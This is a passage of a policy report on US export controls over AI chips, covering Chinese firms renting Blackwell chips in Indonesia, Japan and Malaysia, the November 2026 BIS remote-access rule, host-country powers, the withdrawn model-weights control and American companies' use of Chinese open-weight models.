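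Chinese factories lack EUV lithography machines and have struggled to get enough fast memory, which suggests that restrictions on chipmaking equipment have worked better than those on finished chips. A finished chip fits in a suitcase, so it is easier to smuggle than a lithography machine, which is the size of a bus and needs constant service from its maker.

### Doing more with fewer chips

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute could match the rival's present models in about 27 months without any more chips. Across the plausible range, it would take 17 to 47 months.

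The rival, however, can also use better algorithms, and on more chips. Efficiency gains therefore do less damage than they seem to when a government wants to stay ahead, but they will eventually defeat an effort to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's reach. Letting a model make repeated attempts, as in Ansari's example, would shorten the delay further.

Evidence also suggests that efficiency gains favour those who already have a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) concluded that most of the measured improvement came from methods that work best at large scale, and that progress for small models was much slower.

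The Chinese company DeepSeek became the usual example of training a capable model with less computing power. It reported training its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, at a cost of about $5.6 million for the final run. But the H800 was a powerful chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023, so V3 is evidence of both clever engineering and a badly drawn export threshold.

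### Training at many sites

Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating compute partly because big clusters are hard to hide. Training spread over many places would weaken that argument.

Volunteers and start-ups already train models over the internet. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model with machines on three continents, and in early 2026 a group called Templar trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion words and word fragments. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the product of those two numbers, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B, roughly a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the former US reporting rule. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest such projects used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models, but that their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared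 with 5-fold for leading models.

A large company could spread its training over big data centres joined by fast links. In 2025, Epoch AI described how 23 sites could support a 10-gigawatt training run. Each site would draw more than 400 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station, and would be hard to hide. Hiding a run of that size would take thousands of small sites, all of which would need chips from the same few suppliers.

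Sastry and colleagues recommend regular reviews of which technologies the controls on compute include. They also warn that a narrow model for a military or other harmful purpose may need very little compute. A limit on chip sales would not stop someone from training such a model.

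## Chinese companies renting restricted chips abroad

A company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent it. The United States does not let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China, but INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, rented about 2,300 of them in Jakarta, where they stayed. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes the arrangement as legal.

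According to PC Gamer, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Inspur, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist since 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent. Aivres then sold 32 racks of servers for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company that had already lined up INF Tech as the customer. The chips were therefore meant for a Chinese user from the start, but no Chinese company bought them.

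The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent, the owner of WeChat, had made a larger deal in Japan, contracting for much of the capacity of an Osaka data centre with about 15,000 Blackwell chips. The operator was Datasection, a Japanese company that used to specialise in marketing data. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reported that ByteDance, TikTok's parent, was working with a Southeast Asian firm called Aolani Cloud to install roughly 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, at a possible cost of more than $2.5 billion. Aivres was again the supplier.

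Some customers carried their data abroad instead of sending it over a network. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, built AI models in data centres there and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025).

### Why a rental was not an export

US export law regulates where chips are sent, and in these deals the chips did not go to China. The headquarters test did not restrict the deals either, because the company that received the chips in Jakarta was Indosat, an Indonesian company.

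BIS had also held for years that renting out a computer is not an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that the EAR do not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It took a similar view of software on an American server that foreigners could use but not download. A data centre could therefore rent a chip to a customer in Shanghai even if the same chip could not be shipped there.

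The most dangerous uses were an exception. In May 2025 BIS warned that a chip supplier might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A model for banks and hospitals would not normally trigger this requirement.

The rule of November 2026 makes several assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster calls these assertions contestable. Operators who thought the rentals were lawful may still have to argue that they were.

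### Customer checks and a bill in Congress

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers carry out know-your-customer checks. Providers would have had to identify each foreign customer and its owners, make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The department did not finish the rule before President Biden left office.

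Customer checks of this kind would have shown the government who was renting, which it often did not know. But they would not have covered INF Tech, because its provider, Indosat, was neither American nor reselling an American provider's service.

The Remote Access Security Act would go further by adding remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department may regulate under the statute behind the EAR, so that BIS could require a licence for the rental itself. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the current version in 2025 and told Congress that China could use the cloud as "a real tool to sidestep" the export rules. The House had passed an earlier version in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

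In January 2026 the House passed the new version by 369 votes to 22. By mid-November, still only the House had passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The chip bills senators were promoting at that time dealt with other matters, such as reviewing export licences, tracking chips and pressing allies to restrict chipmaking equipment.

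### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS acted without the new statute. Its rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, meaning it applies while BIS collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. The main part of the rule is section 744.24 of the EAR.

Section 744.24 controls chips according to how a data centre will use them, and does not treat cloud service as an export. According to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of compute to companies covered by the rule. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China.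 BIS decides applications case by case.

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. Aivres could not protect itself by never asking Indosat who the customer was. The rule also directs data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

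The customer's location does not matter. A Chinese company's office in Singapore counts as Chinese, and so would engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives, because section 744.24 covers both direct and indirect access to the computing power.

A volume is significant if the chips' combined TPP exceeds 12,000,000. An operator can't stay below this figure by splitting a customer's chips between two "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The definition leaves unclear whether sites count as linked if a customer rents from two unrelated operators and connects the sites itself, as some volunteer projects already do to train models over the internet.

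The usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply, so buying the chips inside a foreign-made server does not exempt them.

The boldest part of section 744.24 covers chips already abroad. If Indosat bought chips for Indonesian customers and later rented them to INF Tech, it would need a licence for the change, even though the chips stayed in the same racks under the same owner. The requirement applies to any company that holds the chips, even if it had no part in the original export. The US government is therefore claiming the right to approve a contract between an Indonesian company and a Chinese one about chips in Jakarta.

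Data centres that already had such customers before the rule appeared must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or "face future export restrictions". This threat suits cloud providers, which soon have little to offer without new chips. American officials can't shut down a server in Jakarta, but they can block future chip deliveries.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, because BIS thinks they pose less of a security threat. The exemption spares some ordinary business but is hard to check, because the chips that choose videos for TikTok can train a language model the following week. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that providers can often tell large-scale training from inference using billing and technical data they already hold, without reading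 the customer's files, but telling recommender training from language-model training is probably harder.

A licence decision under section 744.24 thus depends on where the chips are, who operates them and who ultimately owns the customer. The evidence for each comes from a different source. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but only the operator has the rental contract, and the customer's ownership may be recorded in a corporate registry in a fourth country. BIS needs all three facts to prove a breach, so hiding one is enough to evade the rule.

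Another part of the rule covers Chinese companies that design chips instead of renting them. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. They have fewer ways to show this if the designer or its parent is in a country to which exports need a licence. That should make it harder to repeat the scheme in which TSMC's silicon reached Huawei through other companies.

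### What fits under the threshold

It takes 759 Nvidia H200s (TPP 15,824 each) or 334 B200s (TPP 36,000 each) to exceed the 12,000,000 limit. The table applies the B200 figure to the three rentals.

| Chips | Number | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H200s just over the limit | 759 | 12.0 million | 1 |
| B200s just over the limit | 334 | 12.0 million | 1 |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
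| Tencent in Japan | up to 15,000 | up to 540 million | up to 45 |
| ByteDance's plan for Malaysia | 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 |

These multiples are approximate because some Blackwell versions are faster than the B200. The limit is still far below what the large Chinese companies were renting. INF Tech's 32 racks held 72 chips each, and it could have kept only four of those racks without a licence.

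Four racks are still enough to train a useful model. DeepSeek reports that training its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s. On 758 such chips, the same work would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. A company that stayed below the threshold could therefore repeat a training run that impressed the industry at the end of 2024, though the resulting model would be far behind the leading models of 2026.

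Inference would be easier to fit under the limit than training. A training run needs its chips to work closely together, while a company can run inference for users in Thailand at one small site and for users in Brazil at another. If the two sites are separate, each can stay under the limit. BIS says it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models, but a limit on each data centre is better suited to preventing training.

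### Five countries and an exemption for American companies

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. Indosat, for example, now needs a licence even for chips that only Indonesian hospitals will use. BIS regards the five countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

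*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need this licence, provided that BIS gets monthly reports. Oracle can therefore keep importing chips to its data centre in Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, while its Indonesian competitors wait for permission. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates that the data centre has the equivalent of 84,000 H100 chips.

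The security reason for the difference is that the United States can much more easily order Oracle than Indosat to hand over records or drop a customer. But the exemption also moves business to American companies in countries that were trying to build their own cloud industries, and the governments of those countries are likely to notice.

American ownership does not exempt Oracle from section 744.24. Oracle would need a licence to expand the Batam site and rent more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies. The threshold is less than 1% of the site's capacity.

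Because Japan is not on the list of five, Datasection can import chips for most purposes without a country licence, but it can't serve Tencent at anything near the reported scale unless BIS agrees.

### Rentals inside the United States

The rule does not seem to cover data centres in the United States. Although Section 744.24 refers to data centres "wherever located", a company needs a licence only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, all of which involve a foreign country. A chip that arrives in Virginia and stays there goes through none of these. BIS's summary also refers to "overseas data centers".

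Under this rule, a Chinese company could rent 5,000 B200s in Virginia without a licence, whereas an operator in Jakarta would need a licence to rent the same company 334. The difference would make sense if the US government knew much more about customers at home. It does have more power to find out about them, because it can subpoena an American data centre's records and order it to stop the rental. But Commerce did not finish its 2024 proposal, which contained a general duty to identify foreign customers, so officials first need a reason to ask.

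Either of the earlier proposals could fill this gap. Customer checks would show who was renting chips in the United States, and the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence for remote access to the chips wherever they were.

### For and against cutting off the rentals

The case for the rule is that a rented chip does the same work as a bought one. If the United States wants to limit Chinese developers' compute, it makes little sense to block exports of a chip but let them use it remotely. ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwell chips would have provided as much compute as about 82,000 H200s, without the conditions that BIS attaches to H200s sold to China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said China had exploited such gaps "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

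Supporters can also point out that rental and smuggling are closely connected. Megaspeed rents compute to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspect it of sending chips on to China. ABC News reports that the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. As long as serving Chinese customers from Malaysia was lawful, a large order from a company like Megaspeed did not look suspicious in itself.

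One objection to the rule is that rental was the safer way to let Chinese companies use the chips. A cloud provider can suspend an account in minutes and keeps records of how much compute a customer uses and when, whereas nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. If the rule pushes Chinese developers out of foreign data centres, some will use Chinese chips and some will buy smuggled ones. Either way, the United States will know less about their compute use.

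This would be a strong objection if American officials had been able to see the records, but Indosat had no general duty to tell Washington about INF Tech, and the public learned of the deal from reporters. The licence applications due by February should give BIS its best list yet of such customers. If BIS grants some licences on condition that operators report and can cut customers off, it will gain information and keep some control. If it refuses them all, the critics' prediction becomes much more plausible.

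The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may now train their models in China and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), published on 5 December. The firm's data suggest that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, about 20 times the power of Oracle's site in Batam. If that figure is roughly right, Chinese developers can train elsewhere, and the rule will delay them and raise their costs more than it will stop them. Smuggling would also have been a bigger problem than the known court cases suggest.

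The rule appeared less than three weeks ago, and the same firm counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have already delayed or cancelled since then. Operators may still recover some of that business by getting licences or finding customers elsewhere. The loss also falls unevenly, because a big American provider has many other clients, while a company like Datasection may depend heavily on one.

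China's commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. They were warm towards each other but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

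A recent precedent gives reason to take the threat seriously. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. The following month China announced much wider controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The remote access rule could be suspended in the same way, and operators who expect this have a reason to keep their Chinese customers for now.

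The remaining objection is that Chinese companies will rent through shell companies. A Singapore firm with a local director and a hidden Chinese owner can sign the contract, and a data centre operator in Thailand has no special skill in tracing owners. BIS has few people in the region to check.

Large rentals are harder to hide behind a new company. At the price Indosat paid, 334 Blackwell chips cost about $14 million. Anyone renting that much equipment needs money and engineers, so a new company with no known product should worry any operator trying to obey the law. The "knowledge" standard is useful here because it covers deliberate ignorance as well as lying.

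The threat of future export restrictions is less useful against an operator who is part of the scheme. Indosat has a large business to protect and will want more chips in a year or two, so for Indosat the threat is serious. An operator set up to serve one hidden customer can buy all its chips at the start, and the customer may have finished training the model by the time BIS refuses the operator another shipment.

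## What Malaysia and other host countries can control

Host country officials can inspect a data centre in Jakarta or Johor, while American officials can't, because the building, staff and machines are all on the host country's territory. Malaysia has had more reason than most countries to find out how much power this gives it.

### Who owns and rents the chips in Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, is the hub of the country's data centre industry. Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). By November 2026 the government had approved 117 projects, of which 55 were operating.

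Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that the 117 projects could draw up to 23,500 megawatts. That figure is a poor guide to what companies will build, because it is more than twice what Epoch AI estimates all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. A former manager of one Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators in the region reserve electricity far ahead of demand to lock in the price, and set aside half of it for Chinese clients. This comes from one anonymous source, and nobody seems to have published the Chinese share of Johor's capacity.

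Several countries can have a stake in the same data centre, as one site in Johor shows. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips there for Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, owned the data centre. Speedmatrix is a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Malaysia could give orders to YTL and Speedmatrix, but Alibaba could use the chips with little more in Johor than a network connection.

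### The permit rule of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone moving high-performance American AI chips out of or through the country would need a permit and have to give 30 days' notice. The ministry said this would "close regulatory gaps" while it considered adding the chips to its list of strategic goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025).

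The legal text is narrower than the announcement. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that exporters must give notice only if they know or believe that the chips may serve activities connected with weapons of mass destruction. On that reading, someone who sends chips to a Chinese shopping company need not tell the ministry, though the firm left open whether the ministry would demand notice anyway. The text is also broader than the announcement in one respect, because it covers advanced chips from any country.

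A company that deliberately breaks the rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million, about $5 million. That is roughly the price of 16 servers with eight advanced chips each, so a large smuggling operation could treat it as a business expense. Individuals face up to ten years in prison, which is probably a better deterrent.

Sixteen months after the announcement, the ministry was still trying to find out whether companies had lawfully re-exported any chips they had brought into Malaysia (Malaysiakini, *Miti: Companies linked to Nvidia scandal not in the clear*, 2026). Customs and other enforcement agencies would help (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked parliament how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the controls "if we don't even know who are importing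 these chips". He wanted the United States to supply a list of importers (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

The permit rule could not have given him that list, because it covers chips leaving or passing through Malaysia, and he needed to know about the ones arriving. Officials had made what the ministry called routine verification visits to data centres that Speedmatrix used, but an inspector who doesn't know how many chips came in can't tell whether any are missing. The rule also doesn't cover rentals, since a rented chip stays where it is.

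### Malaysia's response to the US rule

When the United States announced its November 2026 rule on chips and remote access, Johari said operators should comply. He also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they applied to data centres serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

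Within days BIS had added Megaspeed and six related companies to its trade blacklist. Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise every data centre operator not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services. This was advice, though some news reports called it an order. The ministry did promise action against anyone who had broken the law.

The two governments did not agree on which of the companies were in Malaysia. The United States listed three there, but the ministry said that one of them, PT Megaspeed International, was neither a Malaysian company nor a tenant in any Malaysian data centre. Tan Ai Leng describes it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

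Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim sounded more defiant on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would let Washington require American companies to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but would reject any condition that stopped Chinese companies from investing and making chips for their own markets. He was talking about factories, and did not tell data centres to ignore the new licence requirements. Five days later he called the restrictions quite worrying and had two ministers assess their effect (Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026)).

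Malaysia has a lot to lose from a dispute with the United States, which was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in that period. Its semiconductor trade with the United States is worth RM233 billion, almost twice as much as those data centre approvals. Lenders were already nervous before the rule appeared. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cites banking executives who said about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centres had stalled.

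### What a host can order

Malaysia has so far relied on advice, visits and a permit rule, but a host state can do much more. The table lists the main powers, assuming the host's own law provides for them.

| Order | What the host could gain | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | A count of the chips on site | It reveals little about what the chips are computing |
| Registration and reporting | A record of operators, capacity and types of work | Operators may lie or leave things out |
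| Customer checks | The names of renters and their owners, and grounds to refuse them | Renters can use shell companies or go to another country |
| Cutting the power | An immediate stop to all work | Every other customer on the site loses service too |
| Seizure | Possession of the chips | Investors may stay away, and suppliers may refuse parts and support |

Norway already requires data centre operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads. Malaysia could get much of what Johari requested from Washington by imposing a similar duty that also covers the chips themselves, since a host country doesn't need a foreign government's permission to question companies in its territory.

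A government can easily give one of the harsher orders, but it would struggle to do so repeatedly, because cutting the power to a data centre over one tenant would make lenders wary of financing others. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious trouble at 12% of the data centre projects they examined outside the United States, and Malaysia's rate was above average.

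Hosts also depend on foreign chips. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had hardware information. A host could defy Washington for a while with the chips it already had, but its data centres would fall further behind with each new generation of chips. Chinese chips are the obvious alternative. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Noah Tan (2026) thinks American rules could push data centres towards them, but notes that Chinese suppliers have few to export for now.

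Foreign ownership also complicates a host country's control. In Richardson and colleagues' data, foreign companies operated about 53% of the projects by investment value and domestic companies 11%, with no identified operator for the rest. A host can give orders to a foreign company's local staff, but the parent company decides whether to expand there and must also obey its home government.

Customers can leave as well. According to Noah Tan, Chinese companies have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. These contracts make leaving expensive, especially in the middle of a large training run, but a customer that has finished training can take the model with it.

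### Which countries have AI chips to govern

Hosting data centres might give weaker states some influence over AI developers. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), observe that the United States can regulate these developers because they are American, and the European Union can because they want its customers. Most countries have neither advantage. The paper argues that a country with the right data centre could instead use its power over its own territory to require developers to submit their data and algorithms for an audit before training began. Its rules would then shape models that people use worldwide.

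To find out how many countries could do this, the researchers checked the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) in October 2023. They recorded each provider's cloud regions and which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent in each one, then interviewed ten experts about the results. The table gives some of their counts. The H100 dates from 2023, the A100 from 2020 and the V100 from 2017.

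| Country | Cloud regions | With AI chips | With H100s | With A100s | With V100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| China | 36 | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| Japan | 9 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Singapore | 6 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Indonesia | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Malaysia | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All 39 countries with regions | 187 | 101 | 9 | 48 | 81 |

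Only 30 countries had any of these chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call 17 of them the "Compute North", because they had A100s or H100s, the chips most useful for training. The other 13, including Malaysia, had only V100s, which may be too slow for training but can run models. These 13 countries form the "Compute South", where a government could decide which AI systems companies deploy on local machines but would have little influence over how developers build them. All other countries, including the poorest, are in the "Compute Desert".

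The experts attributed the pattern partly to distance. A voice assistant needs a server near its users, while a developer can usually send a training job to the United States with little loss of performance. This weakens the argument that hosting gives a country power, because training is the activity a host would most want to audit and the easier one to place elsewhere.

The census counted regions rather than chips, so a region with a handful of V100s counted the same as one with thousands. It also left out Google's own AI chips and all private clusters. That matters for Malaysia, where much of the growth since 2023 has come through specialised companies such as Speedmatrix. A country's place in this classification can also change quickly. Malaysia had one region with six-year-old chips in 2023, and by 2026 it was the planned site for 36,000 of ByteDance's Blackwell chips.

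*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), the larger census that ITPro summarised, was later work by the same researchers and found only three more countries with AI chips. It separated three questions: how much compute is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. The study covered nine providers with about 70% of the world market. Malaysia now does well on the first question, but all of its advanced chips and many of the companies that run them are foreign.

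Richardson and colleagues estimated how much of the world's data centre capacity the United States could claim jurisdiction over if ownership counts as well as location. They started from an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States. American companies operated 48% of data centres elsewhere, measured by value, and 48% of the remaining 46% is 22%, which brings the total to about 76%. The estimate is rough, and a legal claim is weaker than control, but it suggests that many host countries share their power over data centres with the United States.

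### Orders from several governments

When governments share power over a data centre, their orders can conflict. Suppose an American company runs a data centre in Johor for a Chinese customer. The US government could order the company to drop the customer, and Malaysia could forbid it to do so. If the chips came from a third country, that country could attach its own condition to further deliveries. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that China's National Intelligence Law may bind Chinese operators abroad, so they may face similar conflicts.

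Malaysia has avoided such a conflict by telling operators to follow the American rule. The nearest precedent for an open conflict is a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. A federal judge in New York issued a warrant for them in December 2013, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. Ireland told the American courts to respect its sovereignty and offered to consider a request under the two countries' legal assistance treaty, but it did not forbid Microsoft to comply.

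An appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016. While the Supreme Court was considering the case, *United States v. Microsoft*, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever the data centre is. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, and the Supreme Court dismissed the old dispute as moot. The provider's home state therefore obtained the power it wanted by changing its own law. The Act made a smaller concession to host countries by letting a provider ask a judge to cancel some orders that would break the law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States.

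Microsoft could retrieve the emails stored in Dublin from a computer in America, without help from staff in Dublin. An American cloud company could probably cut off a customer in Johor in the same way, before Malaysian officials knew about it. The US government has no such remote control over a data centre that a Malaysian company runs.

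## Controls on model weights and the spread of open-weight models

Limits on chips and data centres control who has a capable AI model indirectly. In January 2025 the United States tried to do so directly by adding model weights to its export control list, but it never enforced the measure. By the time it removed the weights from the list in November 2026, many people in Washington were more worried about weights arriving from China than about American weights leaving.

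### Entry 4E091

The entry for model weights, 4E091 on the Commerce Control List, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of a closed-weight model to any country if the model was trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The bureau would normally approve applications for 18 allies and partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse the rest.

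BIS controlled model weights strictly because anyone who obtained a single leaked copy could duplicate it, keep the model's abilities permanently and remove its safeguards more easily than an ordinary user could. BIS did not control smaller models because companies already stored them around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. It admitted that training compute was only a proxy for ability and said it would consider better measures.

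Under the rule, BIS also claimed authority over foreign models. It treated a data centre full of controlled chips as a factory and the weights as its product, so a French company that trained a large model in France on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to a Brazilian company. People abroad could still use the models through apps and programming interfaces. Foreign employees of American developers could work with the weights without a deemed export licence, which made the rule less strict on this point than the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models.

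The entry did not cover published weights, just as the regulations have mostly not covered published encryption code since 2000. A developer could therefore avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights, which would make them available to everyone, including the people BIS most wanted to keep them from.

Closed models no better than open ones were also exempt, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. BIS expressed this in terms of compute. It asked how many operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most capable open model, and it exempted any closed model trained with fewer. The real threshold was thus the higher of that number and 10²⁶. Someone who retrained an open model privately stayed exempt up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ extra operations, or a quarter of the matching number if that was more. (The rule's introduction gives 2 × 10²⁵,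 apparently by mistake.)

The table shows how this would have worked if matching the best open model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Weights | Recipient | Licence needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed, 8 × 10²⁵ operations | Brazilian company | No, below 10²⁶ |
| Closed, 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Brazilian company | No, below 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Closed, 3 × 10²⁶ | Brazilian company | Yes, and BIS would probably refuse |
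| Closed, 3 × 10²⁶ | An American company's own site in Brazil | No, if the site met security conditions |
| Open, 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Anyone | No |
| The same open model, privately retrained with 5 × 10²⁵ more | Brazilian company | Yes, and BIS would probably refuse |

A weakness of the exemption is that the closed model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could be more capable than any open model and still qualify if its developer had secret methods better than the published ones. BIS itself thought that closed-weight developers had such methods.

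### Guarding copies abroad

American developers often want copies of their models near foreign customers to make the service fast and reliable. BIS therefore let companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners hold controlled weights without a licence almost anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The exporter had to ensure that the recipient had specific security measures against diversion. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet these conditions, eight months longer than for most of the rule.

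Security conditions on exports of model weights address theft better than a list of permitted countries, because thieves bypass licensing and will look for the worst-guarded copy. But an export rule covers only copies sent abroad, so a US rule would miss the worst-guarded copy if it were in California.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, the same month companies were due to start complying. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protests from industry and from American allies and partners. Much of the opposition was to the limits on chips, so the weights entry may have been dropped along with the rest of the rule rather than for its own faults. In November 2026 BIS formally removed the weights entry, 4E091, without replacing it, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. Nobody has experience of how such a control works in practice.

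### Chinese models inside American products

The day after the November rule took effect, two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the result of a seven-month investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee. It examined three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one helps with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day, and another summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only because an independent developer recognised the underlying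 model. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer. A payment ban like the one on gambling sites would therefore have had no payments to block, and spending records are a poor guide to how widely companies use Chinese models.

Other measures suggest that use is widespread. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story, reports that the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese in October. Both figures call for some caution, because a company can download a file once and serve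 millions of people with it, and OpenRouter attracts customers looking for low prices.

The chairs mainly fear dependence on Chinese AI, which they compare to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. Some new licences for Chinese models already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

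The Huawei comparison is only partly convincing. A telecoms network needs spare parts and maintenance from its supplier, while a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though replacing one that is embedded in a larger system would take up to six months. Companies could lose access to the next version, which matters more the faster models improve.

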